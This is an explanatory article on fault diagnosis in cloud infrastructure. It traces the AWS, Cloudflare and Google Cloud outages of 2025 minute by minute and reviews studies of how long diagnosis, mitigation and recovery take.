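# Why Diagnosing Failures in Automated Infrastructure Takes Hours

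## What does it mean to diagnose a failure in automated infrastructure?

Diagnosis, or fault localization, means finding which component of a computer system, or which change to it, is causing a failure, well enough to act on the answer. At large online services, this is the job of responders, the engineers on call when something breaks. The infrastructure they manage is largely automated. Software places programs on machines, restarts the ones that crash and routes traffic around problems, and it keeps doing so while responders investigate. An incident is an unplanned disruption that needs a response, and an outage is a severe incident. Some outages last most of a day, and in several famous ones, engineers spent most of the time on recovery after finding the fault.

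### The parts of a cloud service

An online shop runs as many small programs, called microservices, on shared machines in data centres, though it looks like a single program to a customer. Each microservice does one job, such as searching the catalogue or charging a card, and calls others over the network for whatever else it needs. Winchester, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity at Scale*, counted 64,751 microservices, running as almost 1.9 million copies, in two weeks of records from the Chinese internet company Alibaba. In that time, 15 billion requests from outside set off 97 billion calls between microservices, or six to seven per request. Meta, which owns Facebook, has fewer microservices (18,500) but runs more copies (12 million). Half of Alibaba's microservices had at most two others calling them, while one had 13,030 callers, about a fifth of the deployment. The deployment also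 changed every day, so any diagram of it would soon be out of date.

Automated systems, together called the control plane, configure, place and repair the machines and programs that do the actual work, which engineers call the data plane. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains the division. When a customer starts a virtual server, the control plane finds a physical machine with room and sets up the server's network connection, storage, credentials and security rules. Once the server is running, it belongs to the data plane. AWS deliberately keeps data planes simpler than control planes, so it expects them to fail less often.

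Almost every account of an outage also mentions the Domain Name System (DNS), load balancers and health checks. DNS translates a name such as www.amazon.com into the numeric address that computers use, as AWS's *What is DNS* explains. A load balancer spreads incoming requests over several copies of a program. It regularly sends each copy a small test, called a health check, and normally stops sending requests to copies that fail. If every copy fails the check, the load balancers described in AWS's *Health checks for your target groups* send requests to all of them anyway, so a faulty check cannot by itself cut off the service.

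Automatic failover moves traffic away from a failed machine or site without waiting for a person. In an AWS example, a website runs on six servers, two in each of three data centres, and DNS answers contain only the addresses of servers that currently pass their health checks. A configuration push sends new settings to many machines at once, so a wrong setting can reach all of them within minutes.

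A retry is a repeated call after the first one fails or takes too long. Retries get a request past a brief fault, but they can make an overload much worse. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a five-level chain of calls ending at a database. If every level makes three attempts, a struggling database receives 243 times its usual load (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3).

### The stages of an incident

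*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha et al., 2026) divides a standard incident into four stages. In detection, monitoring software or a customer notices a problem. In triage, engineers judge how serious it is and assign it to a team. In diagnosis, the team works out the cause, and in mitigation, it acts on that cause to end the harm. Recovery, the return of every affected system to normal, may continue for hours after mitigation.

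In practice, responders can mitigate a failure before diagnosing it, or without diagnosing it at all. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from its handbook for reliability engineers, warns responders in a major outage against the instinct to look for the cause first. They should get the system working as well as it can, by diverting traffic or switching off parts of it, and save the logs for later.

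Companies like to sum all this up in one figure, usually MTTR, and the figure hides a good deal. Martin Check, an engineering manager at Microsoft's cloud business Azure, breaks it down in O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*:

time to mitigate = time to detect + time to engage + time to fix

Timing starts when customers are first affected, even if no alarm has gone off. "Engage" covers the time until the right engineer is working on the problem, and "fix" runs from then until mitigation. Azure's teams found that detection took ten times as long when customers noticed an outage before monitoring detected it. This breakdown does not time diagnosis separately from repair, because "fix" includes both.

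Two incidents can each take three hours to mitigate for different reasons. In one, the alarms don't detect the problem for two and a half hours, and an engineer then quickly reverses a bad change. In the other, an alarm sounds at once, but finding the fault takes nearly all the time. Better diagnostic tools would help only in the second case.

The letters in MTTR have no fixed meaning. The R can stand for repair, which excludes delays before the repair begins, or for recovery, which Atlassian, a software company, measures from the failure until the system is fully operational again. The M normally stands for "mean", but GitLab's *Incident Metrics* defines MTTR as a median and measures only until mitigation. The choice of endpoint can change the result by hours. According to the times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers identified the source of the October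 2025 outage after 50 minutes and restored the broken DNS records after 2 hours 37 minutes, but the event lasted 14 hours 32 minutes.

Averaging over many incidents does not solve the problem. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations at Google to show that mean times to recovery or mitigation are a poor basis for making decisions or spotting trends. In *Tales from the VOID*, Nash (2022) also found MTTR unreliable, using a public database of nearly 2,000 incident reports from 660 organizations.

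### Metrics, logs and traces

Responders cannot look inside a running service directly, so they rely on telemetry, the data the system records about itself. Telemetry comes in three main kinds. Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as the share of requests that fail. Logs are timestamped records of single events. A trace records one request's path through all the services that handled it.

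Suppose a shopper presses "pay". A checkout service receives the request and calls a payment service, which calls an accounts service to look up the card. This time the lookup takes 1.4 seconds. The payment service times out after one second and returns an error, and the shopper sees an apology message.

Metrics usually raise the alarm. The failure rates of checkout and payment have both jumped since 14:05. The failure rate of accounts is flat because it still completes every lookup, but it does so too late, and its response time has risen. A responder who looks only at errors would start with the wrong two services.

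The logs hold more detail. Payment's log records a call to accounts that timed out, and accounts' log records a lookup that took 1.4 seconds. A busy service writes an enormous number of such lines, and the responder has to work out which lines in different logs belong to the same request. Google recommends giving each request a unique identifier that every service copies into its records, which lets the responder match the lines without guessing.

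Traces build on the same idea. Winchester and colleagues explain that every call in Alibaba's records carries an identifier for the original request and a dotted number for its place in the sequence. In the shop, the call from checkout to payment would be 0.1 and the call from payment to accounts 0.1.1. Software can use these numbers to put the calls in order and show their durations side by side, which makes the slow lookup easy to spot.

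The trace doesn't show why the lookup was slow, because it covers calls between services and not what happens inside one. The responder therefore goes back to the metrics and logs, this time for the accounts service alone. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, defines observability as the ability to infer a system's internal state from its telemetry, and notes that diagnosis requires matching up metrics, logs and traces across many components.

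### Diagnosis as a search

Responders use this evidence to form a hypothesis about the cause, then test it. If it is wrong, they form another. How long this takes depends on how much each test rules out. Suppose exactly one of 64 components is at fault, and each is equally likely to be the one. Checking them one by one takes about 32 tests on average. At ten minutes a test, that is more than five hours.

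For very large systems, Google suggests bisection instead, which means splitting the system in two, examining the traffic between the halves, and repeating the process on the half that is misbehaving. This narrows 64 components to one in six tests, which take an hour. Bisection needs about log₂ N tests for N components, against roughly N/2 for checking them in turn, so its advantage grows with the size of the system. For all of Alibaba's microservices, 16 halvings would take 2 hours 40 minutes, while checking one by one would take more than seven months on average.

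In real incidents, few tests rule out half the suspects. If each test covers only an eighth of the remaining suspects, it will usually find no fault and rule out just that eighth, and the average search grows from six tests to about 11, or nearly two hours. However, some suspects are more likely than others, which can help the responder. Recent changes are more likely to be at fault than parts that nobody has touched for months, so one good guess can find the fault sooner than repeated halving.

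Test results can also be misleading. A firewall may block a probe from an engineer's own computer even though the servers can connect to each other. Detailed logging can slow a service further, and the responder then cannot tell whether the fault or the logging caused the slowdown. If six independent tests are each right nine times in ten, all six will be right in only about 53 percent of searches (0.9⁶).

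Bisection also assumes a single fault. Two faults among 64 components could be any of 2,016 pairs, which take at least 11 yes-or-no tests to tell apart. Both halves of the system may look broken, so a test rules out neither. A responder who repairs one of the two faults may see no improvement and reject a correct diagnosis.

Finally, the evidence can change during the search. During the October 2025 outage, AWS put new servers into service before their network settings had fully arrived. Load balancer health checks alternated between failing and passing, so automation kept removing healthy machines from DNS and putting them back. Someone who tested half the machines, then the other half ten minutes later, would have been testing a system that had changed in between.

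Google describes a simplified case from App Engine, its platform for running other people's applications, that combines several of these difficulties. One application became nearly ten times slower, although its traffic had not grown and nobody had recently changed its code. A developer noticed that the slowdown coincided with a rise in one type of database read, which suggested a missing index. Traces then showed that requests for images, which never touched that database, were also slow, so the theory was wrong. The traces also showed a gap of about 250 milliseconds in which the application made no calls, and the tracing tool could not show what was happening during that time.

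The application's owners had a public launch the following week, so the engineers stopped searching and advised them to move to the machines with the most processing power, which made the delays tolerable. The cause, found later, was a bug in the application that created a new entry in an access list whenever anyone visited a certain path. An automated security scanner had created thousands of entries this way in half an hour, and the application was checking all of them on every request.

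### Root cause and contributing factors

Google names the bug as the root cause, meaning the fault that started the trouble. But the bug was old, and the slowdown began only when the scanner ran. Without the check on every request, the extra entries would have done little harm.

The AWS report follows the same pattern. It gives the root cause as a latent race condition, a flaw that does damage only when two programs happen to act in a particular order. Here the programs were two copies of the software that updates DNS records. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but it ran unusually slowly, and the check was out of date by the time it applied the plan. Meanwhile, the other copy had applied a newer plan and begun to delete old ones. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one, and the clean-up then deleted that old plan, along with every address for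 the database service DynamoDB in that region. The deletion also left the system in a state that the automation could not repair. If any of the earlier steps had gone differently, the addresses would have survived.

For this reason many researchers prefer to speak of contributing factors. The physician and safety researcher Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that naming a "root cause" after an accident is "fundamentally wrong", because an overt failure needs several faults at once. The engineer John Allspaw applied the argument to software in Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012). The title describes factors that must all be present for the accident to happen, since none of them could cause it alone.

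In Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025), Lorin Hochstein argues that the older method, root cause analysis, rests on a mistaken model of how complex systems fail. Vincent Theobald-Vega, a health and safety expert, had defended the method to him, saying that it gives bad results when people do it badly, and had recommended an official British guide to doing it well. Hochstein read the guide and still held his view. Nash adds the practical objection that the method can make people less willing to admit mistakes.

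The repairs AWS announced support the critics' view that the race condition was not the whole explanation. The company promised to fix the race condition, but also to block incorrect DNS plans, limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove, and test a recovery procedure that had failed under load.

Responders in the middle of an incident need only one condition that is still present and that they can change. They cannot act on a list of factors when some of them are already in the past. By 12:38 that morning, AWS engineers had traced the outage to the state of DynamoDB's DNS records. The slow program's delay and the race condition were over, but the addresses were still missing, and people could restore them by hand.

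## Where did the hours go in three large outages?

The AWS engineers found the first fault fairly quickly, but putting the addresses back took them another hour and 47 minutes, and the disruption went on for almost twelve hours after that. At Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many large websites, engineers searched for more than two hours before they knew what had triggered the November 2025 outage, then stopped most of the harm in under an hour. Google Cloud's engineers found the cause of their June 2025 outage within ten minutes, but one region took about three hours to recover.

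### AWS, 19–20 October 2025

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. In each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world), hundreds of load balancers distribute its traffic, and automation continually updates its DNS records as machines come and go. A program called the Planner checks the load balancers and writes a plan listing which of them should receive traffic and how much. Programs called Enactors write the latest plan into Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

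Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the design in a talk that December, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each plan becomes a separate set of records in Route 53. One record at the top, called the alias, points to the set in force, and customers' computers always look up the alias. To change plans, an Enactor builds a complete new set and then moves the alias to it. It must first take a lock, a marker that only one Enactor can hold at a time. An Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again later.

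The race condition described earlier grew out of delays in getting this lock. With invented plan numbers, like those in Howard's slides, it went as follows:

1. One Enactor picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in force. It then fails to get the lock several times in a row. While it waits, the Planner produces dozens of newer plans.
2. Another Enactor finishes applying plan 145 and starts the clean-up process, which deletes very old plans.
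3. The delayed Enactor finally gets the lock. It does not repeat its check, so it moves the alias from plan 145 back to plan 110.
4. The clean-up process deletes plan 110 because of its age, and the alias now points to nothing.

Any computer that looked up DynamoDB's address in that region now got a reply with no addresses and no error.

Howard thinks this would have been a large but short outage if nothing else had gone wrong, because the Enactors constantly install new plans and the next one would have replaced the missing records. A safety feature prevented that. Whenever an Enactor moves the alias, it also updates a rollback record so that operators can return to the previous plan. Route 53 makes both changes or neither. The plan in force no longer existed, so the rollback record had nothing to point to, and Route 53 rejected the whole update. Every later plan failed the same way, and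 a person had to step in.

In *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), Lorin Hochstein points out that the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record were all meant to make the system more reliable. He also reports that the AWS team built a mathematical model of the system after the outage and found that changes made after the original design had introduced the race condition, so a model built at design time would not have caught it.

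The addresses disappeared at 23:48 Pacific time. Gavin McCullagh, an AWS engineer who worked on the response, described the search in an interview with Gergely Orosz (2025), *How AWS deals with a major outage*. A few seconds before the first DynamoDB alerts, an unrelated fault had begun to drop traffic on a network that connects part of the region to the outside world. AWS's automated triage finished at 23:54 and pointed to the network. This was reasonable, since a network fault can break a database and the network and database problems had started at about the same time. The responders also had to move their call to a backup conference system. From 00:08 they worked on the network.

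At 00:26, a message in the incident chat made the responders realize something bigger was wrong. They split the call in two at 00:27, and by 00:31 the DynamoDB group had looked up the database's address with dig, a standard command-line tool, and seen that the records were wrong. The separate DynamoDB investigation took four minutes to find this, but it didn't begin until 39 minutes in.

Howard says his team alone received hundreds of alarms during the same period. One pointed directly to the cause, but it took 15 minutes to find. The DNS records also had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed down tired engineers comparing them in the middle of the night.

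The repair was slow for a different reason. Nobody had ever overwritten these records by hand, because the automation had always done it, and many of the team's repair tools needed a working Enactor. McCullagh says seven DynamoDB engineers joined the call, including people who had built the Enactors. He works for AWS, but he gives specific times for their arrival, between 00:35 and 00:50. His account doesn't support the explanation in The Register, a British technology site, which had blamed the long outage on experienced staff leaving Amazon.

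By 01:15, before the full repair, the responders had forced the correct addresses into the DNS of an internal AWS network. This brought back several services, including the ones that check users' identities. To fix the public records, they stopped the automation, deleted the broken alias and created a new one that pointed to a surviving backup set. AWS says all the DNS information was back at 02:25. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as their systems' stored copies of the empty answer expired.

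By then, the DynamoDB outage had already damaged EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A program in EC2 manages the physical machines and holds a lease on each one, which it renews by checking the machine every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Customers' running servers kept working, but EC2 would not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

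When DynamoDB returned, the lease manager tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added more work to the queue. The manager was fully busy but made no progress, and the overload sustained itself after its original cause was gone. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this, and the engineers worked carefully for fear of making it worse. After trying several measures, they limited incoming work at 04:14 and began restarting selected lease-manager machines, which emptied the queues. By 05:28 every physical machine had a lease again.

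New servers could now start, but each needed network settings before it could communicate, and a backlog of settings had built up overnight. The system that distributes them began falling behind at 06:21 and returned to normal speed at 10:36.

That backlog caused the alternating health checks described earlier, and the switching overloaded the health-check system, which delayed the checks. The delays then triggered automatic failover between data centres, which took more working capacity out of service. Customers had connection errors from 05:30, AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 06:52, and engineers switched off the automatic failover at 09:36. That brought the healthy machines back into service and ended the errors from lost capacity.

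The engineers still had to lift the limits they had placed on EC2, which they did gradually between 11:23 and 13:50. AWS dates the end of the event to 14:20, but some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, were still waiting for their clusters to recover. Redshift's automation had tried to replace machines while EC2 could not supply new ones. Operators restored the last affected clusters at 04:05 on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

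AWS engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses without knowing how the DNS records had become empty. More than three hours later, at 05:38, while recovery continued, they finished switching off DynamoDB's DNS automation worldwide. By then they knew that a race condition existed, but not exactly how it worked, and they didn't have a validated fix until 22 October.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Traffic to a Cloudflare customer's website passes through a program called the core proxy. One of its modules, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a feature file, which lists the traits it considers. A database query generates a new version of the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare quickly distributes it to machines around the world because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

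In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025), Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, traced the outage to a change in database permissions. At 11:05 UTC, engineers made some underlying tables visible to database users who had previously seen only the main ones. The query that built Bot Management's feature file asked for a table by name without specifying a database, so it now also returned the underlying table's columns, filling the file with duplicates. Bot Management normally used about 60 features and had reserved memory for at most 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the module failed and the proxy returned errors to visitors. Prince says the file doubled in size, but 60 features would have to more than triple to pass 200, and he does not explain the difference.

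The engineers were rolling out the permissions change gradually across the database cluster. A query that ran on an updated part produced a bad file, and one that ran elsewhere produced a good file. Every five minutes the network could receive either kind, and it failed or recovered depending on which one arrived. Prince calls such recoveries very unusual for an internal error, and they led the team to suspect an attack. Then, by coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page went down. The page ran on another company's infrastructure and depended on nothing at Cloudflare, so some engineers thought an attacker was hitting both. In the incident chat, they wondered whether this was another of the recent Aisuru attacks, which were floods of malicious traffic.

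An automated test had caught the problem at 11:31, and an engineer began investigating a minute later. But the first clear symptom appeared in Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products use. The team tried to repair that service until 13:05 by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, but Workers KV was failing because it relied on the proxy.

The same bad file also affected customers differently because Cloudflare was moving traffic from an old version of the proxy to a new one. The new version returned errors. The old version kept serving pages but gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots turned away real visitors. The crash message included a worker thread's name and a generic programming error, but didn't mention the file or the 200-feature limit. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, argues that logging the specific error, with an alert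 for a sudden rise in such errors, could have saved an hour or two. That is a plausible guess, because such a log entry would have led engineers to Bot Management instead of to storage or an attacker.

At 13:05 the team made Workers KV and Access, a login service, bypass the current version of the proxy, which reduced the harm before anyone knew the trigger. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the feature file was responsible, and they started on several repairs at once. The fastest was to restore an earlier version of the file. They stopped the generation of new files at 14:24, confirmed that the earlier version worked, and had it running worldwide by 14:30.

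Restarting the remaining services took until 17:06. Meanwhile, from about 14:40 to 15:30, so many customers tried to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, where they manage their settings, that they overloaded it.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's outage also began with bad data that automation spread around the world, but the engineers recognized it almost at once. The program that failed was Service Control, which checks whether each request to a Google Cloud service has permission and is within its quota. According to Google's full incident report, available in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google had added code for a new kind of quota check on 29 May, releasing it one region at a time as a precaution. The gradual release didn't reveal the fault, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the release.

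At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update added a policy with blank fields, and Google's databases copied it to every region within seconds. The new code in Service Control could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers were at work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Google does not explain how they did it so fast, but the symptoms were much plainer than Cloudflare's. The failing program crashed repeatedly in every region, right after a change to the data it read, whereas Cloudflare's system recovered every few minutes, which led people to look for an attacker. Google's new code also had an emergency switch, called a red button, that could turn it off. The switch was ready to roll out about 25 minutes into the outage, and engineers had deployed it everywhere within 40 minutes.

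Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, many copies of Service Control restarted together and all read from the same database, which could not handle the load. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random, increasing time between attempts, but Service Control did not. Engineers had to slow down the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. According to the full report, recovery there took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes.

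Google's preliminary account on its status page (2025) gives slightly different times. It puts the start at 10:49, mitigation in all regions except us-central1 at 12:48, and the end at 13:49, for a total of three hours. *Incident Review* (2025) by GitLab, a Google customer, supports the longer figure. It lists GitLab's own disruption as 2 hours 56 minutes, ending at 13:46 Pacific time. A few Google products took longer to recover because of backlogs and reduced capacity. The last was a service for running AI models, which recovered at 18:18, according to the status updates in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025).

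### Time to diagnose and time to recover

The table compares the three outages. Times in brackets are measured from the first harm. "Cause found" marks the end of diagnosis, even if engineers could not yet explain how the fault arose.

| Outage | First harm | Detection | Cause found | Main harm stopped | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 (Pacific time) | 23:48 | 23:52 (4 min) | 00:38 (50 min) | 02:25 for DynamoDB (2 h 37 min) | 14:20 (14 h 32 min) |
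| Cloudflare, November 2025 (UTC) | 11:28 | 11:31 (3 min) | 13:37 (2 h 9 min) | 14:30 (3 h 2 min) | 17:06 (5 h 38 min) |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 (Pacific time) | 10:49 | by 10:51 (2 min) | by 10:59 (10 min) | 12:48 in most regions (1 h 59 min); 13:49 in us-central1 (3 h) | 18:18 (7 h 29 min) |

The start time of Cloudflare's outage is uncertain. Prince's report opens with 11:20, but its timeline puts the first customer errors at 11:28. The table uses 11:28, and using 11:20 would add eight minutes to every interval. Orosz says it took about two and a half hours to find the cause, which fits counting from 11:05, when engineers changed the permissions.

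By any of these measures, Cloudflare's outage was slow to diagnose. Finding the trigger took engineers 71 percent of the time before the main repair. In Google's outage, the recovery was slow, since the search for the trigger took at most ten minutes out of three hours. Detection took only minutes in all three outages, so earlier alarms would have saved very little time.

Recovery also took up most of AWS's outage. The search for the DNS fault took about a third of the time until DynamoDB was back, but only 6 percent of the whole event. The 6 percent understates the work of diagnosis, because engineers also had to understand new failures that arose during the recovery. The lease manager took them 1 hour 49 minutes, from DynamoDB's return to the start of the measures that worked. The load-balancer problem went undetected for 82 minutes, and engineers then took 2 hours 44 minutes to switch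 off the failover that was removing healthy machines. AWS has not published how much of the roughly four and a half hours engineers spent on these two problems went to diagnosis and how much to trying repairs.

The "main harm" also ended at different times for different customers. The AWS outage was over by 02:40 for a company that only needed to read its database, but one that had to start new servers that morning could have had problems until the afternoon.

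### What the operators' accounts leave out

These times come mainly from the companies that had the outages, and their reports describe the technical failure far better than the response. The summary that AWS published in October 2025 shows that the diagnosis took 50 minutes, but not that responders spent much of that time on the wrong problem. It also omits the coincidental network fault, the alarm that engineers overlooked and the repair tools that did not work. Those details came out in December, through Howard's talk and McCullagh's interview. Hochstein could not remember anyone from Amazon discussing an incident response in such detail before, but he was disappointed that Howard's closing lessons did not cover how to design systems that are easier to diagnose.

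AWS's summary was also vague about why one Enactor fell behind, mentioning only "unusually high delays". In The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Orosz complained about the missing explanation. Howard later conceded that the wording was too ambiguous and explained that the Enactor had repeatedly failed to get the lock.

Cloudflare published Prince's report, including the faulty code, within a day, but only admitted a month later, in *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing similar outages, that it had taken too long to resolve the problem. Its own security systems had kept engineers from tools they needed, and some internal systems had gone down along with the network. When Cloudflare announced in 2026 that it had completed the plan, it added that only a handful of people had held emergency access, which covered few tools. Neither post gives the number of minutes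 lost to these access problems, so outsiders can't tell whether they prolonged the search, the repair or both. *Code Orange* also puts the length of the outage at about two hours and ten minutes, nearly an hour less than the timeline in Prince's report, without explaining the difference.

The emergency switch had reached every region within 40 minutes, but according to the preliminary account, most regions were mitigated only after almost two hours. Google's report does not explain this delay, and the overload in us-central1 does not account for it in other regions. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, also asks why the business needed policy data to reach the whole world almost instantly. Google promises to spread such data in stages from now on, and he wonders whether the resulting differences between regions will cause a future outage.

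Live updates are an even worse guide to when engineers found a cause. Google did not post its first notice until 11:46, almost an hour into the outage, because the system for publishing notices had failed too. Workspot's *GCP Service Alert* (2025), a customer's copy of the updates, shows that Google at that point attributed the trouble to its Identity and Access Management service. Google first told the public at 12:41 that it had identified the root cause. According to the report's timing, its engineers had identified it about an hour and 40 minutes earlier.

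Customers can check when a service failed and when it returned, as GitLab's record shows, but they have to rely on the operator for the time of diagnosis. Even the operator may be unsure. In Prince's timeline, the engineers were confident at 13:37 that the feature file was responsible, yet in the entry for 14:24 they also identified Bot Management and a bad file as the source of the errors. If the later entry marks the real diagnosis, the search took 2 hours 56 minutes and the worldwide repair took six minutes.

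## How long does diagnosis usually take?

Engineers probably find the cause of most incidents in less than an hour. The three outages above may not be typical, because they are famous partly for having lasted so long, and most collections of incidents don't record diagnosis time separately. *KRCA* (2026), a paper about a diagnosis tool at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, does. Before the tool was introduced in October 2025, engineers there inspected the system by hand, layer by layer, and took about 52 minutes on average to locate the root cause. The average for the AWS, Cloudflare and Google outages was 63 minutes.

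A typical search at Kuaishou was probably shorter than the mean of 52 minutes, because a few very long searches can pull a mean up. The figure also covers only what the company calls failures, which may exclude emergencies that engineers end quickly and with little harm.

### The length of whole incidents

"Hours, not minutes" describes the total length of severe incidents better than the time spent on diagnosis. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used 1,247 news stories and company reports found on the web to study 597 unplanned outages from 2009 to 2015. The outages affected 32 popular services, including Gmail, Netflix and WhatsApp, and 69 percent had a published duration. Those caused by power failures and natural disasters tended to last longest. Nearly every type of cause led to at least one outage of an hour or less and at least one of more than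 50 hours.

For his bachelor's thesis, *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports* (2025), Danny Bunschoten collected 979 reports from Google's public status site. He kept the 258 that mentioned a root cause and timed each incident from its posted start to its posted end.

Incidents in Nash's database, the VOID (Verica Open Incident Database), are shorter. More than half of those in its 2021 report ended within two hours, according to the trade publication ITOps Times. This may be because the VOID also includes social media posts and brief status notices.

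Some of the longest times come from a service that runs AI models for Microsoft's customers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers all 156 of its high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. A quarter of the April incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate. But 96 percent of all the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address customers use to reach a particular model. Engineers also resolved 27 incidents during business hours, so some of the time may have been spent waiting for the next working day.

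| Source | Incidents | What the clock covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KRCA* | Failures at Kuaishou, 2024 to October 2025 | Finding the root cause | Mean of about 52 minutes |
| ITOps Times, on the VOID | 1,803 public reports from 598 organizations | Whole incident | More than half under 2 hours |
| Bunschoten | 258 public Google reports | Posted start to posted end | Medians of 3.4 to 5.8 hours, depending on the cause |
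| Gunawi and colleagues | 597 public outages, 2009 to 2015 | Downtime | Medians of 1.5 to 24 hours, depending on the cause |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 severe incidents at Microsoft, April to June 2025 | Time to mitigate | Slowest quarter over about 32 hours in April and 49 in May |

Only the Kuaishou figure covers diagnosis alone. The others also include detection and repair, and sometimes recovery, so they are only upper limits on diagnosis time.

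Companies with complete internal records often publish only relative times. *Diviner* (2026) covers several thousand incidents in systems that rank and recommend content, and reports mitigation times as multiples of the overall median. Median times vary more than tenfold, even within a single category of cause. Some incidents end when an engineer reverses a change, while others require repairing data or retraining a model.

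*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services, reporting durations in unspecified "time units". Mitigation took 72 percent longer on average for generative AI incidents, at 1.12 units compared with 0.65. People rather than monitoring software detected 38.3 percent of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent of the others, and many of their reports had to pass from one team to another.

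### What delayed engineers at Microsoft Teams

Long incidents don't always involve a long search for the cause. For *How to Fight Production Incidents*, Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022) read the postmortems of severe incidents at Microsoft Teams, a chat and video-meeting service, and noted what caused each incident, how engineers mitigated it and what delayed them. Balasubramanian still cited the paper in 2026 as his evidence that cloud incidents take a long time to detect, diagnose and mitigate. Andrey Satarin gives the paper's detailed figures, which cover 152 incidents, in a 2023 talk of the same title.

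A complex root cause was the main reason for slow mitigation in only 11 of the incidents, or 7.2 percent. In 30 percent, engineers already knew the cause but lost time to poor documentation, slow deployment or manual work. In another 7.2 percent, mitigation depended on someone outside the team. Mitigation went smoothly in 27.6 percent, and the reason for any delay was unclear in a further 27.6 percent. Of the 68 incidents with a clear reason for delay, complex causes delayed about one in six, while documentation, deployment or manual work delayed about two in three.

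These figures count incidents and give only one reason for each, so a two-hour search followed by a three-hour deployment could appear simply as a deployment delay. *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, a Microsoft summary by Wang, Bansal and colleagues, attributes 30 percent of the delay to manual steps, but the underlying categories add up to 46 of the 152 incidents and don't show how much time was lost in each.

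Detection caused problems less often. Monitoring worked as intended in 52 percent of the incidents. In 17 percent, either no monitor existed for the problem or the telemetry did not cover it, and in 10.5 percent the monitor had a bug. Code bugs and failures in other services took significantly longer to detect than other causes. Some of the more detailed results rest on very few cases. Satarin reports that failures in other services caused 42 percent of the incidents that monitoring could not detect, but this is only three of seven incidents.

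Engineers could often manage with a partial diagnosis. Bugs in code or configuration caused 40 percent of the incidents, yet nearly 80 percent of all incidents ended without a fix to either. The most common remedy was to roll back a change (22.4 percent), followed by changes to the infrastructure (21.1 percent). Rolling back was also much faster than writing a fix. To roll back, engineers need to know which release caused the problem, but not which line of code.

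Wang and colleagues instead conclude from the same data that faster diagnosis would reduce the total duration of some types of incident, because engineers mitigated these quickly once they knew the type.

### How many incidents follow a change

Responders often start by asking what has changed. Google's 2016 handbook attributes roughly 70 percent of the company's incidents to changes to a live system, a figure Bunschoten quotes. Other collections of incidents suggest lower shares, though the figures don't measure quite the same thing.

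Gunawi and colleagues labelled 54 outages as upgrade problems and 34 as configuration problems. Seven had both labels, so the total is 81 outages, or a third of the 242 with a known cause. Their percentages are lower (16% for upgrades and 10% for configuration) because they divide by the number of labels, and one outage can have several. However, a configuration problem can be old, and some outages they labelled only as bugs may have followed a new release.

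The Teams figures give only a wide range for the share of incidents that followed a recent change. Engineers rolled back a change in 22.4 percent of incidents, and presumably at least those followed one. Code bugs, configuration bugs and deployment errors together account for 52.7 percent, but some of the bugs may have been in place for months.

Bunschoten's thesis is more relevant to the question. He attributed 107 of his 258 Google incidents to code, configuration or incompatible software versions. Of those 107, 83 (about 78 percent) appeared soon after the fault was introduced, which is 32 percent of all the incidents. A language model did most of the sorting, and its labels matched his own almost nine times in ten.

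The outside figures are probably too low, because outside researchers can count only the changes that a report mentions, while Google's engineers could check their own records. But the 70 percent figure is a single rounded number from one company, and it is ten years old.

Asking what changed may only produce a long list. Suppose a company made 100 changes in the hour before an incident, and there is a 70 percent chance that one of them caused it. Each change then has, on average, a 0.7 percent chance of being the cause. The question helps much more when there are only a few recent changes, or when one of them went to exactly the machines that are failing. In the other 30 percent of incidents, no recent change is the cause. The race condition at AWS, for instance, was already in the system.

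### Why averages mislead

Suppose a team has ten incidents, nine lasting 20 minutes and one lasting 10 hours. The median is 20 minutes and the mean is 78 minutes, though no incident lasted close to 78 minutes. The median is the better guide to how long the next incident will last, but the 10-hour incident accounts for 600 of the 780 total minutes, or 77 percent.

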